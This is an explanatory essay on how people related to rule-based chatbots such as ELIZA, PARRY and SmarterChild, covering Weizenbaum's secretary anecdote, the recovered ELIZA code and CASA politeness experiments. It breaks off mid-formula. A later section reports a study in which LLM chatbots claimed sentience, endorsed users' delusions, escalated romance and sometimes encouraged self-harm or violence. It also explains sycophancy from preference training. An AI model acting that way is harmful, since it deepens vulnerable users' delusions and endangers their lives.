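# What chatbots before deep learning revealed about people's relationships with conversational software

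## How chatbots worked before deep learning

A chatbot is a program that converses with a person in ordinary language, by text or by voice. ELIZA, the first to become widely known, ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s. It was a rule-based chatbot, which means it matched a user's words against hand-written patterns and returned hand-written replies. Most chatbots that the public used over the next fifty years worked in a similar way. Today's best-known chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on large language models, which are neural networks that are trained on large amounts of text and compose their replies word by word.

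The older programs were simple, and people formed relationships with them all the same. Users confided in them, came back to some of them for company, insulted them and tried to trick them. In a story that Korducki (2025), in *This 1960s Chatbot Was a Precursor to AI*, retells, even the secretary of ELIZA's author reportedly asked him to step out so that she could talk to the program in private. Four terms cover most of this behaviour, and their meanings need fixing before any of the evidence comes in:

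- Self-disclosure is telling a partner personal information, especially sensitive information. A user who types an invented problem to see what the program does has disclosed nothing, though the transcript may look the same.
- Attachment is an emotional bond that shows in seeking contact with a partner and in distress at losing it. Someone who asks a bot for the weather every morning is not attached to it on that ground alone.
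- Abuse of a bot means insults, threats or sexual harassment directed at conversational software. The term describes what the user does and leaves open whether software can suffer.
- Manipulation is getting a person or a program to act by deception or pressure that bypasses its judgement or its rules. A bot that poses as an admirer to extract bank details manipulates its user. A user who talks a bot into ignoring its instructions manipulates the bot.

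The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read more understanding into a program's words than the program has. To judge how much more, we need to know how much the program understood, and for ELIZA we can determine that exactly.

### One exchange with ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, wrote ELIZA for a computer that many people could use at once. The user typed a message on a typewriter connected to the computer, and the same typewriter printed the reply. His paper *ELIZA* (1966) describes the method in enough detail for others to copy it. A general engine did the matching, and a separate file, the script, supplied the keywords, patterns and replies. The script that made ELIZA famous, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, one who follows the psychologist Carl Rogers and mostly reflects clients' statements back to them.

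Suppose a user running DOCTOR types "Well, I am worried about the exam but my mother is not." ELIZA scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in its list of keywords. "Well" is not on the list, so when the scan reaches the comma, the program discards everything before it. The next two words, "I" and "am", are both keywords. ELIZA treats "but" as the end of a phrase and, because it has already found a keyword, discards the rest of the sentence. This leaves only "I am worried about the exam".

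This cut changes the conversation because ELIZA responds to the highest-ranked keyword it has found. In DOCTOR, "my" has rank 2 and "I" has rank 0, so if the mention of the mother had stayed in the sentence, the reply would have been "TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY". Weizenbaum's reason for the ranking was psychological. A person who complains that everybody laughed at them usually has somebody in mind, so "everybody" outranks "I" and ELIZA asks who it was. The highest rank in the script, 50, belongs to "computer" and "machine", which lead to replies such as "DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU".

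During the same scan, ELIZA swaps the pronouns and their verbs, so that "I am" becomes "you are". It then tries the patterns attached to "I" in turn on "YOU ARE WORRIED ABOUT THE EXAM". The patterns for wanting something, being sad and being happy fail, but (0 YOU ARE 0) matches. A zero stands for any number of words, including none, so the pattern splits the sentence into four pieces: an empty one, YOU, ARE, and WORRIED ABOUT THE EXAM. This pattern has four reply templates. The second is HOW LONG HAVE YOU BEEN 4, where 4 stands for the fourth piece, so ELIZA prints "HOW LONG HAVE YOU BEEN WORRIED ABOUT THE EXAM". The program uses the templates in rotation, so if this were the first sentence of its form in the session, ELIZA would instead ask whether the user had come because of the worry.

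The procedure requires no knowledge of what an exam or worry is. Weizenbaum compared it to a foreigner who has caught only the words "I am" and wants to seem interested. His own example was "I am very unhappy these days", but his published script, DOCTOR, would not give that sentence the "how long" reply he described. The script first checks for any of four words, "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" and "sick", and a match produces the sympathetic reply "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE UNHAPPY".

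When a message contains no keyword, ELIZA prints one of four stock remarks, such as "PLEASE GO ON" or "WHAT DOES THAT SUGGEST TO YOU", or it can reuse something the user typed earlier. It stores a reworded copy of a message whenever "my" is the highest-ranked keyword. In the dialogue that Weizenbaum published, a woman says early on that "my boyfriend made me come here". Much later she types the single word "Bullies", and the program prints a question linking it to the boyfriend. The question reads like a therapist's insight, but ELIZA printed it from storage because "Bullies" matched no keyword.

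Weizenbaum picked the therapist role because it let the script work without any stored knowledge of the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes that the question has a purpose and doesn't conclude that the psychiatrist is ignorant of boats. Users likewise read intelligence into the script's replies.

### What the recovered source code corrected

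For half a century almost nobody had seen the original ELIZA program. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research company BBN, wrote a copy in the language Lisp soon after the 1966 article, and it spread among universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 the magazine *Creative Computing* printed a short version in BASIC, which owners of the first home computers could type in. Jeff Shrager, who wrote the BASIC version, argued in his later history, *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), that the copies led people to see ELIZA only as a therapist program.

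In 2021 Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the source code among Weizenbaum's papers. The code is only 411 lines long, according to *Reading ELIZA* (Marino and Berry, 2024). Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) filled in a few missing functions, corrected a one-character error and got the program running on an emulated 1960s computer in December 2024, as they describe in *ELIZA Reanimated*. It reproduced Weizenbaum's published dialogue except in two places, both of which require a type of rule that this earlier version lacks. His article therefore described a working program, though in a later version than the one found. The recovered program also crashed on sentences containing a number, such as "you are 999 today".

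The therapist was one of many ELIZA scripts. Berry (2024), in *ELIZA version variation*, distinguishes at least five versions of the program between 1965 and 1968 and lists scripts that did arithmetic, explained the physics of an elevator and discussed a line of poetry. From 1967, the program could hold three scripts at once. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) add that teachers at MIT and Harvard used these later versions for computer-assisted education.

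The recovered code also contains a teaching mode, which Weizenbaum mentioned in print only once, in passing. Lane and colleagues show that a user could type a plus sign in mid-conversation, get the prompt "PLEASE INSTRUCT ME", add or replace rules, change a keyword's rank and then carry on talking. A user who did this had partly written the program's replies, and so was in a very different position from a therapy patient.

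Shrager goes further and argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for experiments on how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine prints. The article's title, which calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between man and machine, supports him, as does a signed outline of a companion paper full of proposed experiments. But Weizenbaum also wrote in 1966 that the only serious scripts that existed played psychotherapists. It seems that Weizenbaum designed ELIZA as a general platform but most people experienced it as a therapist. Their experience matters more for a history of how users reacted.

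Copies of ELIZA also differed from the original. *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR* (Cerf, 1973) prints a conversation with a DOCTOR program that ran at BBN. The program answered "Goodbye" with a bill for $399.29, although Weizenbaum's script has no rule for goodbyes. A later study that reports results for "ELIZA" may have used any of several programs.

The published ELIZA dialogue, which textbooks have reprinted for decades as a sample of what the program could do, is a showpiece. Marino and Berry found that Weizenbaum had submitted two dialogues with the article, one of them rather ordinary, and that copies of the famous one bear his handwritten edits. They do not think he invented it, but they suspect he used the transcript to tune the program. On ELIZAGEN, Shrager's website on ELIZA's history, the philosopher Peter Millican points out that the "Bullies" reply comes last in its group in the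 script, although a strict rotation would require it to come first, and he suspects some cheating. Anthony Hay, whose modern reconstruction reproduces the whole conversation, answers that, according to the article, the program chooses among those replies at random. Hay probably has the better argument. Printouts that came to light in 2024, from a Harvard experiment in which volunteers typed to the original program, are a better guide to what ordinary users wrote.

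### PARRY, A.L.I.C.E. and the designs that followed

Unlike ELIZA, PARRY had an internal state that stood for a mood or an opinion. Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) presented it in *Artificial Paranoia* as a computer simulation of a paranoid patient, with variables for anger, fear and mistrust. The interviewer could set their initial levels by choosing a weak or a strong version, and could have the program print the values after every reply. Remarks that its rules classed as insulting or threatening raised the values, which influenced the next reply, so the same question could get a civil answer early in an interview and a hostile one later. Early versions still contained many simple rewriting rules, such as answering "Hello" with "Hi". Faught, Colby and Parkison (1974) describe a more elaborate model that derived facts from the input, checked them against the program's own needs and interests,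 and chose an intention before acting.

The conversation that Cerf printed shows the two designs side by side. PARRY keeps returning to crooks in the horseracing racket, a fixed theme of its delusion, and DOCTOR answers "Please go on." Both programs still work. Shrager (2026) reports in *PARRY Parries Again* that PARRY ran again in April 2026 and talked to the original ELIZA.

A.L.I.C.E., which the American programmer Richard Wallace began in 1995, used ELIZA's method with a larger set of rules. Wallace and a group of volunteers wrote tens of thousands of pairs of patterns and replies. A rule could redirect one phrasing to another, so that "Do you know who Socrates is" and "Tell me about Socrates" both led to the answer to "Who is Socrates". Rules could also depend on the bot's previous line. A.L.I.C.E. could quite often give a prewritten answer to a question that ELIZA would have deflected.

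Rollo Carpenter, a British programmer, built chatbots that didn't need script writers. His Jabberwacky, online from 1997, and its successor Cleverbot stored what users typed, along with the line each user was replying to. When a new message arrived, the program searched for a similar point in earlier conversations and returned what a user had said there. The replies could sound startlingly human because people had written them, but they were also inconsistent. Cleverbot might reply that it was a person with a job and a spouse, then contradict this two lines later. Users can also teach a bot of this kind to repeat anything they type, including abuse.

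SmarterChild launched on AOL Instant Messenger in 2001 and appeared in users' contact lists next to their human friends. In *SmarterChild*, Hsu (2025) describes a team of writers, including schoolteachers, book publishers and a rock musician, who composed every reply in a simple programming language that the engineers had made for them. Pattern rules picked out key words and stored details such as the user's name in variables. If a word was ambiguous, the bot asked what the user meant, such as whether "Java" was the coffee, the island or the programming language. When no rule applied, it could turn the user's message into a question, much as ELIZA did. It could also look up the weather, a stock price or a sports score, which gave people a reason to keep it among their contacts.

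Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, on the iPhone from 2011, and Amazon's Alexa, from 2014, used machine learning to interpret requests but still relied on the same kind of hand-written code and replies to respond. A statistical model trained on recordings of speech turned sound into text. A second component matched the text to one of a fixed set of requests, such as setting a timer, and extracted the details, such as ten minutes. Ordinary code then carried out the request, and the assistant spoke a sentence with the number filled in. Employees wrote these sentences in advance, along with the assistants' jokes and replies to marriage proposals.

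### Where "before deep learning" ends

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. A chatbot is better classified by how it produced replies than by when it ran. If a person wrote the words, whole or as a template, and the program only selected them and filled in the gaps, the chatbot belongs to the older kind, even if it used learned components before that step. Siri and Alexa belong to this kind, although they contained deep networks for most of the 2010s, after deep learning took over speech recognition early in the decade.

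The voice assistants of the 2010s qualify under this test. So does Cleverbot, although the people who wrote its replies did not know they were writing for it. Woebot, a mental-health chatbot from 2017, used learned components to classify what users typed, but it also qualifies because its staff wrote its replies. Microsoft's XiaoIce, which started in China in 2014, and the companion app Replika, from 2017, are harder to classify because both came to mix written or retrieved lines with replies that a neural network composed. Their users' attachment is evidence about how people relate to chatbots, but it can't be attributed to scripted replies alone.

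### What large language models change

A determined reader can go through every reply template in DOCTOR in a quarter of an hour. Nobody can do that for a large language model, because it generates its replies only after a user writes something. A prewritten reply is safe only when its pattern fires as the writer expected, so Hsu's claim that SmarterChild would not give false or dangerous answers, because people wrote them all, does not hold for scripts in general. DOCTOR's fourth template for "I am" sentences is DO YOU ENJOY BEING 4, where 4 stands for the words after "I am". "Suicidal" is not among the four words that trigger the script's sympathy, so a user in danger could receive the reply DO YOU ENJOY BEING SUICIDAL. Large language models largely avoid this failure because they can respond to the details of what a person has said, which may well also draw out more self-disclosure than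 "PLEASE GO ON". But developers cannot check these replies in advance, so they have to rely on alignment, the work of making an AI system behave as its users and society have good reason to want.

The first difference users notice between ELIZA and a language model is fluency. Lane and colleagues typed "your spoon is too big" into the restored ELIZA, and one of its answers was "WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN SPOON IS TOO BIG". Mistakes like this regularly showed users that the replies were mechanical. Weizenbaum expected users to explain away odd replies for a while, and even to think better of the program for them, until they had made so many excuses that they could no longer believe it understood them. Language models rarely make such mistakes, so a user who has begun to treat one as an understanding partner gets far fewer reminders to stop. It is also much harder to say how wrong that user is than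 it is with ELIZA, whose rules can be printed out and inspected.

ELIZA's memory was a short queue of phrases containing "my", and it deleted each one after using it, so the user had to keep track of the conversation. SmarterChild stored the user's name and a few other details. Current language models can draw on very long conversations, and many products save notes about the user between sessions. Shrager's 2024 claim that language models are about as lost as ELIZA when a user refers back to earlier parts of the conversation is therefore no longer fair. This difference in memory matters most for attachment, which needs a lasting partner.

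The old programs also had little practical use. ELIZA with the DOCTOR script could only talk, so people returned to it for the conversation or to show it to a friend. People now open a language model to draft a letter or fix code, and may start a personal conversation while doing so. Frequent use, a fair sign of fondness for a program like ELIZA, is therefore a much weaker sign of fondness for a current model. Usefulness also gives people a good reason to trust a model on some matters, and they may extend that trust to matters where it is not justified.

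Rule-based chatbots were not trained on user approval. ELIZA moved on to its next template whether or not users had liked the last one. If users enjoyed flattery from a scripted program, a writer had to notice and add more of it by hand. Language models first learn from text, and then developers usually train them further on judgements of their replies. People, or other models standing in for them, choose the better of two replies, and the training makes replies of the preferred kind more likely. This can increase flattery without anyone intending it, resulting in sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

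## Accounts from people who watched ELIZA's users

Much of what people repeat about ELIZA's users comes from Weizenbaum, who watched some of them type. He told his best-known story, about his secretary, at least three times, and the differences between the versions affect its value as evidence.

### The secretary who asked for privacy

In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) interrupted a technical discussion for five sentences to describe his secretary's conversation with ELIZA. She had watched him work on the program for a long time, and one day she asked to talk with it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote. After he had watched her type a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He took this as a sign of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding, but he considered that success a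 design fault because the program achieved it by hiding its misunderstandings.

The second version is in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Berry and Ciston (2024) reprint both texts in a blog post on the women in the ELIZA story. In the book, the secretary has watched him for many months and "surely knew it to be merely a computer program". She starts conversing with it, and Weizenbaum no longer mentions that she had asked to. His conclusion changes more. He now says he was startled by how deeply people became involved with the program, and that very short exposures to it "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

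Weizenbaum also told the story in an interview that the radio show and podcast 99% Invisible later broadcast. In this version, he asks her into his office, sits her down at the keyboard and looks over her shoulder to make sure everything is working. She makes her request after two or three exchanges.

So it is unclear whose idea the session was. In all these versions, Weizenbaum was watching her and she asked him to leave after a few lines. In both printed versions, she knew ELIZA was a program. Weizenbaum doesn't report in any of them what she typed after he left, how long she stayed or what she thought of the program afterwards.

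Later writers have filled these gaps with details that Weizenbaum's 1967 account does not support. *To chat or bot to chat*, an article on the ethics of mental-health chatbots, says the woman disclosed personal matters and formed a superficial relationship with ELIZA. The narrator of 99% Invisible says she was too entranced to stop. In Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, a woman types the opening lines of the famous published dialogue, as far as "It's true. I am unhappy," then looks round at a smiling Weizenbaum and asks him to leave.

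### The "young lady" and her edited lines

*Joe and Eliza* merges two people whom Weizenbaum described separately, the woman in the published dialogue and his secretary. He called the first a "user" in the 1960s articles and a "young lady" in the 1976 book, and never said she was his secretary. Berry and Ciston find that later writers often confuse the two. They may still be the same person, since someone who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s told Berry and Ciston that the secretary was the original young lady. The researchers have also wondered whether one or both women were composites, or a running joke at MIT. In August 2024 they added that they were fairly certain of the secretary's name and were discussing how to acknowledge her.

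The woman's lines in the dialogue changed between versions. In a copy dated 22 March 1965, she responds to the program's sympathy with "He's right. I am unhappy", which concedes her boyfriend's point, and says that perhaps she could learn to get along with her father. This copy does not mention her mother. Another early version keeps "he's right" but has her say that she needs some help. In the 1966 article, she says "It's true" instead of "He's right" and hopes to get along with her mother. The wording stayed much the same through the 1976 book.

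These changes are small, but they alter the user's words, which are the part of the dialogue that matters as evidence about users. Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations. Jeff Shrager goes further in a note on his web page *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* (2021), calling the dialogue "almost certainly constructed", or at least reconstructed from a real conversation and heavily cleaned up. Either way, the dialogue is not a reliable record of what one person confided to a machine.

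Even an unedited transcript would be hard to interpret, because Weizenbaum's users were told to play a role. He explained in 1967 that before a subject's first conversation with the therapist script, the experimenter told them to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend the program was a psychiatrist and never step out of the role. The replies got worse very quickly when a subject did step out of it. Some of the intimate lines people typed to ELIZA may therefore have been acting rather than self-disclosure.

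### Did ELIZA cause delusional thinking?

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. To show that ELIZA caused delusions, Weizenbaum would have needed users who held a false belief about the program and kept it when someone corrected them. The secretary story contains no such belief. Her request that Weizenbaum leave shows that she regarded what she was typing, or was about to type, as private. People keep their diaries private without believing that the diary understands them, and few employees would want to type anything personal while their boss read over their shoulder. She may also have felt that ELIZA understood her, but there is no evidence of this in the story.

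The 1976 book describes a second incident, which involved more people but has the same weakness as evidence. Weizenbaum suggested setting up the system so that he could read everyone's overnight conversations with it, and people accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts. He took their anger as clear evidence that they were addressing the computer as if it were a person. But they were objecting to Weizenbaum reading their conversations, and people would be just as angry if an employer proposed to read their letters.

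A remark in Weizenbaum's 1966 article is better evidence. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes his statement there that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. These people held a false belief and resisted correction, at least for a while. But they were mistaken about whether a person was replying, which was reasonable in 1966, when almost every typed message anyone had ever received had come from a person. That is different from believing that a known machine understands you. Weizenbaum also gave no figure for how many subjects thought ELIZA was human.

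Weizenbaum's own earlier argument also counts against calling users "delusional" for feeling understood. In his 1967 article, he held that nobody ever understands another person completely, only well enough for some purpose. We feel understood, he wrote, when the other party asks questions we think are relevant. He concluded that, by such criteria, the programs whose conversations he had printed "understood what they were being told". If he was right, a user who felt understood after a relevant question was responding much as people normally do.

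The weaker claim that still holds is that knowing ELIZA was a program did not stop people from treating a conversation with it as personal. The standard definitions of the ELIZA effect differ on whether it concerns how people interpret a program's words or how they treat the program. The usual definition, which follows the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1995 wording, is reading too much understanding into a program's words. The sociologist Sherry Turkle described the effect as a tendency to treat responsive programs as more intelligent than they are, which someone can do without holding a false belief. The eyewitness accounts from the 1960s mostly support Turkle's version.

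### Colby and the case for computer therapy

Weizenbaum's stronger language in 1976 seems to have come more from other people's plans for the program than from new observations of its users. Kenneth Colby, the psychiatrist who later built PARRY, proposed using conversational programs to treat patients. In 1967 Weizenbaum objected mainly on practical grounds. He thought unsolved technical problems would delay such treatment for a very long time, but he allowed that the work might "conceivably lead to some therapeutic developments". By 1976 he was arguing that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can.

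Colby had worked in a large, underfunded state hospital where, according to 99% Invisible, a patient might see a therapist once a month, so the alternative to a program was usually no therapy at all. He knew that many therapists thought treatment required a live human, but he called this an opinion, not a fact. The astronomer Carl Sagan also liked the idea, and in 1975 he imagined rows of booths, like telephone booths, where people could talk to a computer therapist for a few dollars a session.

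Patients need not be deluded to confide in a program. Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed many of the founders of AI for her history of the field, explains the appeal as the freedom to tell "this bunch of tubes" anything, because a machine does not judge. According to Smithsonian magazine, Colby reasoned almost the opposite, that such tools would work because patients would find them hard to distinguish from a human therapist. If Colby's explanation is right, each reminder that the program is a machine would make it less effective, whereas on McCorduck's account the reminders would do no harm.

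Weizenbaum told McCorduck, in an interview that Berry and Ciston quote, that other psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, were "instant converts" and kept urging him to develop ELIZA for psychiatric use. Therapists were also enthusiastic in California, where the System Development Corporation (SDC) ran a copy. Jeff Barnett, who worked there, recalled on Shrager's web page that after *Playboy* printed an article about the program, so many therapists called to offer their expertise that the staff prepared a form letter and a telephone script to put them off. These callers had read about ELIZA in a magazine, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence of what it could do for a patient. Two psychology professors from the University of California, Los Angeles, did come to see it. They laughed and kept calling it perfect, and one of them finally explained that they meant it was perfect for showing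 students how not to do Rogerian therapy.

The quarrel between Weizenbaum and Colby became bitter. McCorduck remembers Weizenbaum attacking his former friend at professional meetings, calling the plan wicked and saying that Colby should be punished for it. The computer scientist John McCarthy took Colby's side and wrote that using programs as psychotherapists "would be moral if it would cure people". A good clinical trial could therefore settle the matter for McCarthy, but not for Weizenbaum, who thought the practice wrong even if it worked. Neither side had such a trial in the 1960s, and anecdotes about users were no substitute for one.

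### Users who helped the program along

Turkle, who taught at MIT and watched many people use ELIZA, found their use of it more playful than Weizenbaum did. The users she describes knew that the program understood nothing. Once they had learned how it responded, some worded their remarks so that it could reply sensibly, knowingly helping to keep up the illusion, while others tried to make it produce nonsense. Weizenbaum had said something similar in 1967. He compared ELIZA to an actor who depends on a script, and he said that users supplied much of what made its replies plausible.

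*Beyond humanism*, an article on relationships between people and chatbots, uses the same point against the idea that the ELIZA effect is a delusion. Most companion and mental-health chatbots advertise that they are artificial, so their users form relationships with them without mistaking a machine for a person. The article counts Turkle among the writers who treat the effect as deception. That label fits her wording about people projecting their complexity onto an "undeserving object" better than it fits the users she watched. The objection works well against the claim that users confuse machines with humans, but less well against claims of subtler errors, since a person can know that a chatbot is software and still overestimate how much it remembers, understands or cares.

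The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who worked with ELIZA in 1967 and 1968, thought its users found meaning in its replies by doing what people do in ordinary conversation. People assume that each other's remarks are relevant, and they work to find the relevance when it isn't obvious. ELIZA's users had to do a great deal of this work. In Garfinkel's earlier experiments, which involved no computer, students asked someone they took for a counsellor yes-or-no questions about a personal problem, and they found sensible advice in the answers, which were random. If people can do that with random answers, their ability to find meaning in ELIZA's replies is weak evidence of anything specific to computers.

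Many people just found ELIZA amusing. Barnett remembered that spouses and partners of the speech-recognition researchers at SDC used to visit in the middle of the night and get in the way, so the staff kept them busy by letting them play with the program. When it became unavailable at those hours, he wrote a new version of Lisp over a weekend just so ELIZA could run on another machine. Nobody in his account asks for privacy or is hard to convince that ELIZA isn't human. Stories like this are rarely retold, which is one reason the famous anecdotes are a poor guide to how people usually reacted.

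### The Massachusetts General Hospital experiment

According to Weizenbaum, some psychiatrists wanted to use ELIZA in psychiatric settings, but Gardner Quarton, a professor of psychiatry who worked at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his group warned against this and helped Weizenbaum resist them. The group wanted to use ELIZA for research. In 1967 Michael McGuire, Stephen Lorch and Quarton described how they had used a time-shared computer to study conversation between two parties. Their subjects could type whatever they liked, and the program, using a slightly modified script called YapYap, responded to selected features of what they typed. Printouts from these sessions came to light in Garfinkel's papers in 2024. Shrager's web page describes them as the only known examples of real people's conversations with the original ELIZA.

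This was a more systematic way to study users than watching a secretary. A human interviewer's tone changes from one person to the next, but a script applies the same rules to everyone, so a researcher can attribute more of the difference between two conversations to the people typing. The typewriter also produced a complete record, so nobody had to rely on Weizenbaum's memory.

Berry and Ciston reprint a short exchange from the paper. A subject types "I have been very depressed", and the program asks to hear more about these feelings. The subject replies that they usually start "whenever I go to work". The program asks for a little more detail, and the subject begins to give it. Two neutral prompts, which expressed no sympathy and claimed no understanding, were enough to move this person from a general complaint to a particular situation, roughly what an interviewer would hope for.

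This single excerpt cannot show whether the subject was really depressed, or whether they would have written the same thing on a blank questionnaire. To learn whether people reveal more to a computer than to a person, researchers have to assign them to one or the other and compare what they say. They also have to ask users what they believe about the program.

### Delusions in conversations with large language models

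"Delusional thinking" describes some users of large language models much better than it describes Weizenbaum's secretary. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behavior, such as expressing romantic interest or endorsing a delusion, and used a language model to apply them to the messages.

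They then checked a sample of 560 judgements by hand. The model's judgements matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time, which is adequate for broad patterns but leaves considerable error in individual figures. Agreement was barely better than chance on the code for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts.

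Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Around half the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. All 19 people treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one log the chatbot said it had feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and that he had to kill its employees. He died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

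In 36.3% of their messages, the chatbots in the 2026 study summarised what the user had just said, much as DOCTOR, ELIZA's therapist script, turned statements back into questions. But in 37.5% of messages they attached grand significance to the user or the conversation, which DOCTOR could not do. They also added to users' theories, such as ones that would supposedly change physics, whereas an ELIZA user would have had to supply the whole theory.

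After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romantic replies may keep people talking, but people already attached to a chatbot would probably talk to it for longer anyway. The study reports correlations, so it can't separate these explanations.

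The responses to people in crisis are the most alarming result. The researchers confirmed 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. They discouraged violence after only 16.7% of the 82 messages about violence towards others. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% in one place and one-third in another.

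The way Moore and colleagues found their participants limits what we can conclude from these numbers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they ran a survey seeking people who felt chatbots had harmed them. They also received logs through the Human Line Project, a support group for such people, and journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories. The researchers then excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so all 19 logs in the sample contain them.

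A study like this can establish that a harm occurs. The logs preserve what the chatbot wrote, and a single message encouraging a suicidal user is enough to show that the safeguards can fail. But the sample would look much the same whether such spirals happened to one user in a thousand or one in ten million. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to know how many people used the chatbots in similar ways and came to no harm. The percentages of messages do not help, since they describe the conversations of 19 people selected because something had gone wrong, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

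The logs also don't show how far the chatbots caused the delusions. The researchers had no diagnoses or medical outcomes for the participants, so they could not tell who would have developed delusions anyway, or whether these were the "quite normal people" Weizenbaum wrote about. The exposures were also not "extremely short", as his were, because many participants talked to a chatbot for months. Moore and colleagues want AI companies to share anonymised records of harmful episodes with independent researchers, and of borderline cases in which a worrying pattern of use led to no reported harm. Researchers could then compare users who came to harm with users who behaved in similar ways and did not.

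## Experiments on whether people treat computers as social partners

Weizenbaum's secretary may have asked for privacy because of the program, or only because her boss was reading what she typed. Experiments can distinguish between such explanations. From the early 1990s, Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues ran dozens of experiments on how people behave towards computers. Their machines displayed or spoke prewritten lines, and the one in the best-known experiment offered even less conversation than ELIZA. If people were polite to that machine, then warmth towards a chatbot would be ordinary behaviour that could be explained without delusions.

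### The claim that computers are social actors

Nass's group claimed that people apply social rules, such as politeness, to computers without believing that computers are people. Researchers call this claim "computers are social actors", or CASA. It is part of a broader thesis, the media equation, which holds that people respond to computers, television and other media much as they respond to real people and places. Reeves and Nass (1996) supported this thesis with 35 studies in *The Media Equation*.

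Reeves and Nass explained this through evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people never needed a habit of checking. Praise from a computer therefore sets off the same response as praise from a person. People can override the response, but this takes effort, and they seldom manage it when tired or busy. Their book's example is a US congressional hearing where the entertainer Shari Lewis had her hand puppet, Lamb Chop, make a statement about television violence. A senator, who presumably knew that puppets have no opinions, then asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop.

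CASA does not explain people's behavior by their beliefs, so it differs from anthropomorphism, the belief that an object has human traits. Nass had not always made this distinction. Nass (1992) wrote in the abstract of a talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, that experienced computer users "exhibit anthropomorphism". Later, in *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) described people as applying social rules to computers mindlessly.

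Reeves and Nass thought the responses were unconscious, so they inferred politeness from differences between groups rather than relying on asking people about it. This method is sensible, but it also means that a participant's denial of being polite to a computer is not evidence against the theory.

The theory is still testable, because Reeves and Nass held that the responses occur in everybody, including technology experts, and that experience doesn't remove them. But in *Building a Stronger CASA* (2020), Gambino, Fox and Ratan point out that Nass and his colleagues set two conditions for the responses. The machine must show enough social cues, and the user must treat it as the source of a message, not just as a channel for someone else's. Nobody has established how many cues are enough, so a defender of CASA can blame almost any failed experiment on a lack of them. That defence is much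 harder to use when the failed experiment repeats one that succeeded for Nass's group.

### The politeness experiment

People usually rate a lesson more kindly when the teacher asks for their opinion than when somebody else does. In 1994 Nass's group published an experiment that tested whether people show a computer the same courtesy. Heyselaar (2023) repeated it from the published scripts and describes each step in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*.

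The original participants were 30 Stanford undergraduates who used computers every day. In a tutoring session, the computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and asked how much they already knew about each one. The students believed the computer was choosing facts to suit them from a set of 1,000, but they all saw the same 20 in the same order. They then took a 12-question multiple-choice test that had no real right answers.

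The computer then scored the test and told every student that the same 8 answers were correct. It also displayed messages praising its own teaching, such as "this computer performed extremely well", which made it clear that a favorable opinion would be the polite one. The researchers otherwise kept the machine as impersonal as they could, with no voice or pictures and no use of "I" to refer to itself.

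Finally, the students rated the tutoring and scoring sessions on 21 adjectives, including "competent", "friendly" and "fair". Ten students did this on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper. On a combined index, the students who stayed at the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who moved to the other computer. Ratings on the same computer also varied less, with an average standard deviation of 2.0 instead of 2.5. The researchers took the smaller variation as a sign of white lies, since honest opinions tend to differ more than polite ones.

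Heyselaar repeated the two computer conditions in 2022 with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. The spread was also similar, at 2.2 for the group that used the same computer and 2.1 for the group that used the other.

### What ten people per group can show

The effect size *d* is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. The 1994 result had a *t* statistic of 3.5 with ten people in each group, which gives a *d* of about 1.6 (3.5 × √(1/10 + 1/10)). That is very large for a psychology experiment, and nearly as large as the average height difference between men and women. In Heyselaar's data, *d* was −0.03, which is almost no difference.

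Researchers can work out in advance how many people they need to detect an effect of a given size. For two equal groups, a good approximation is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

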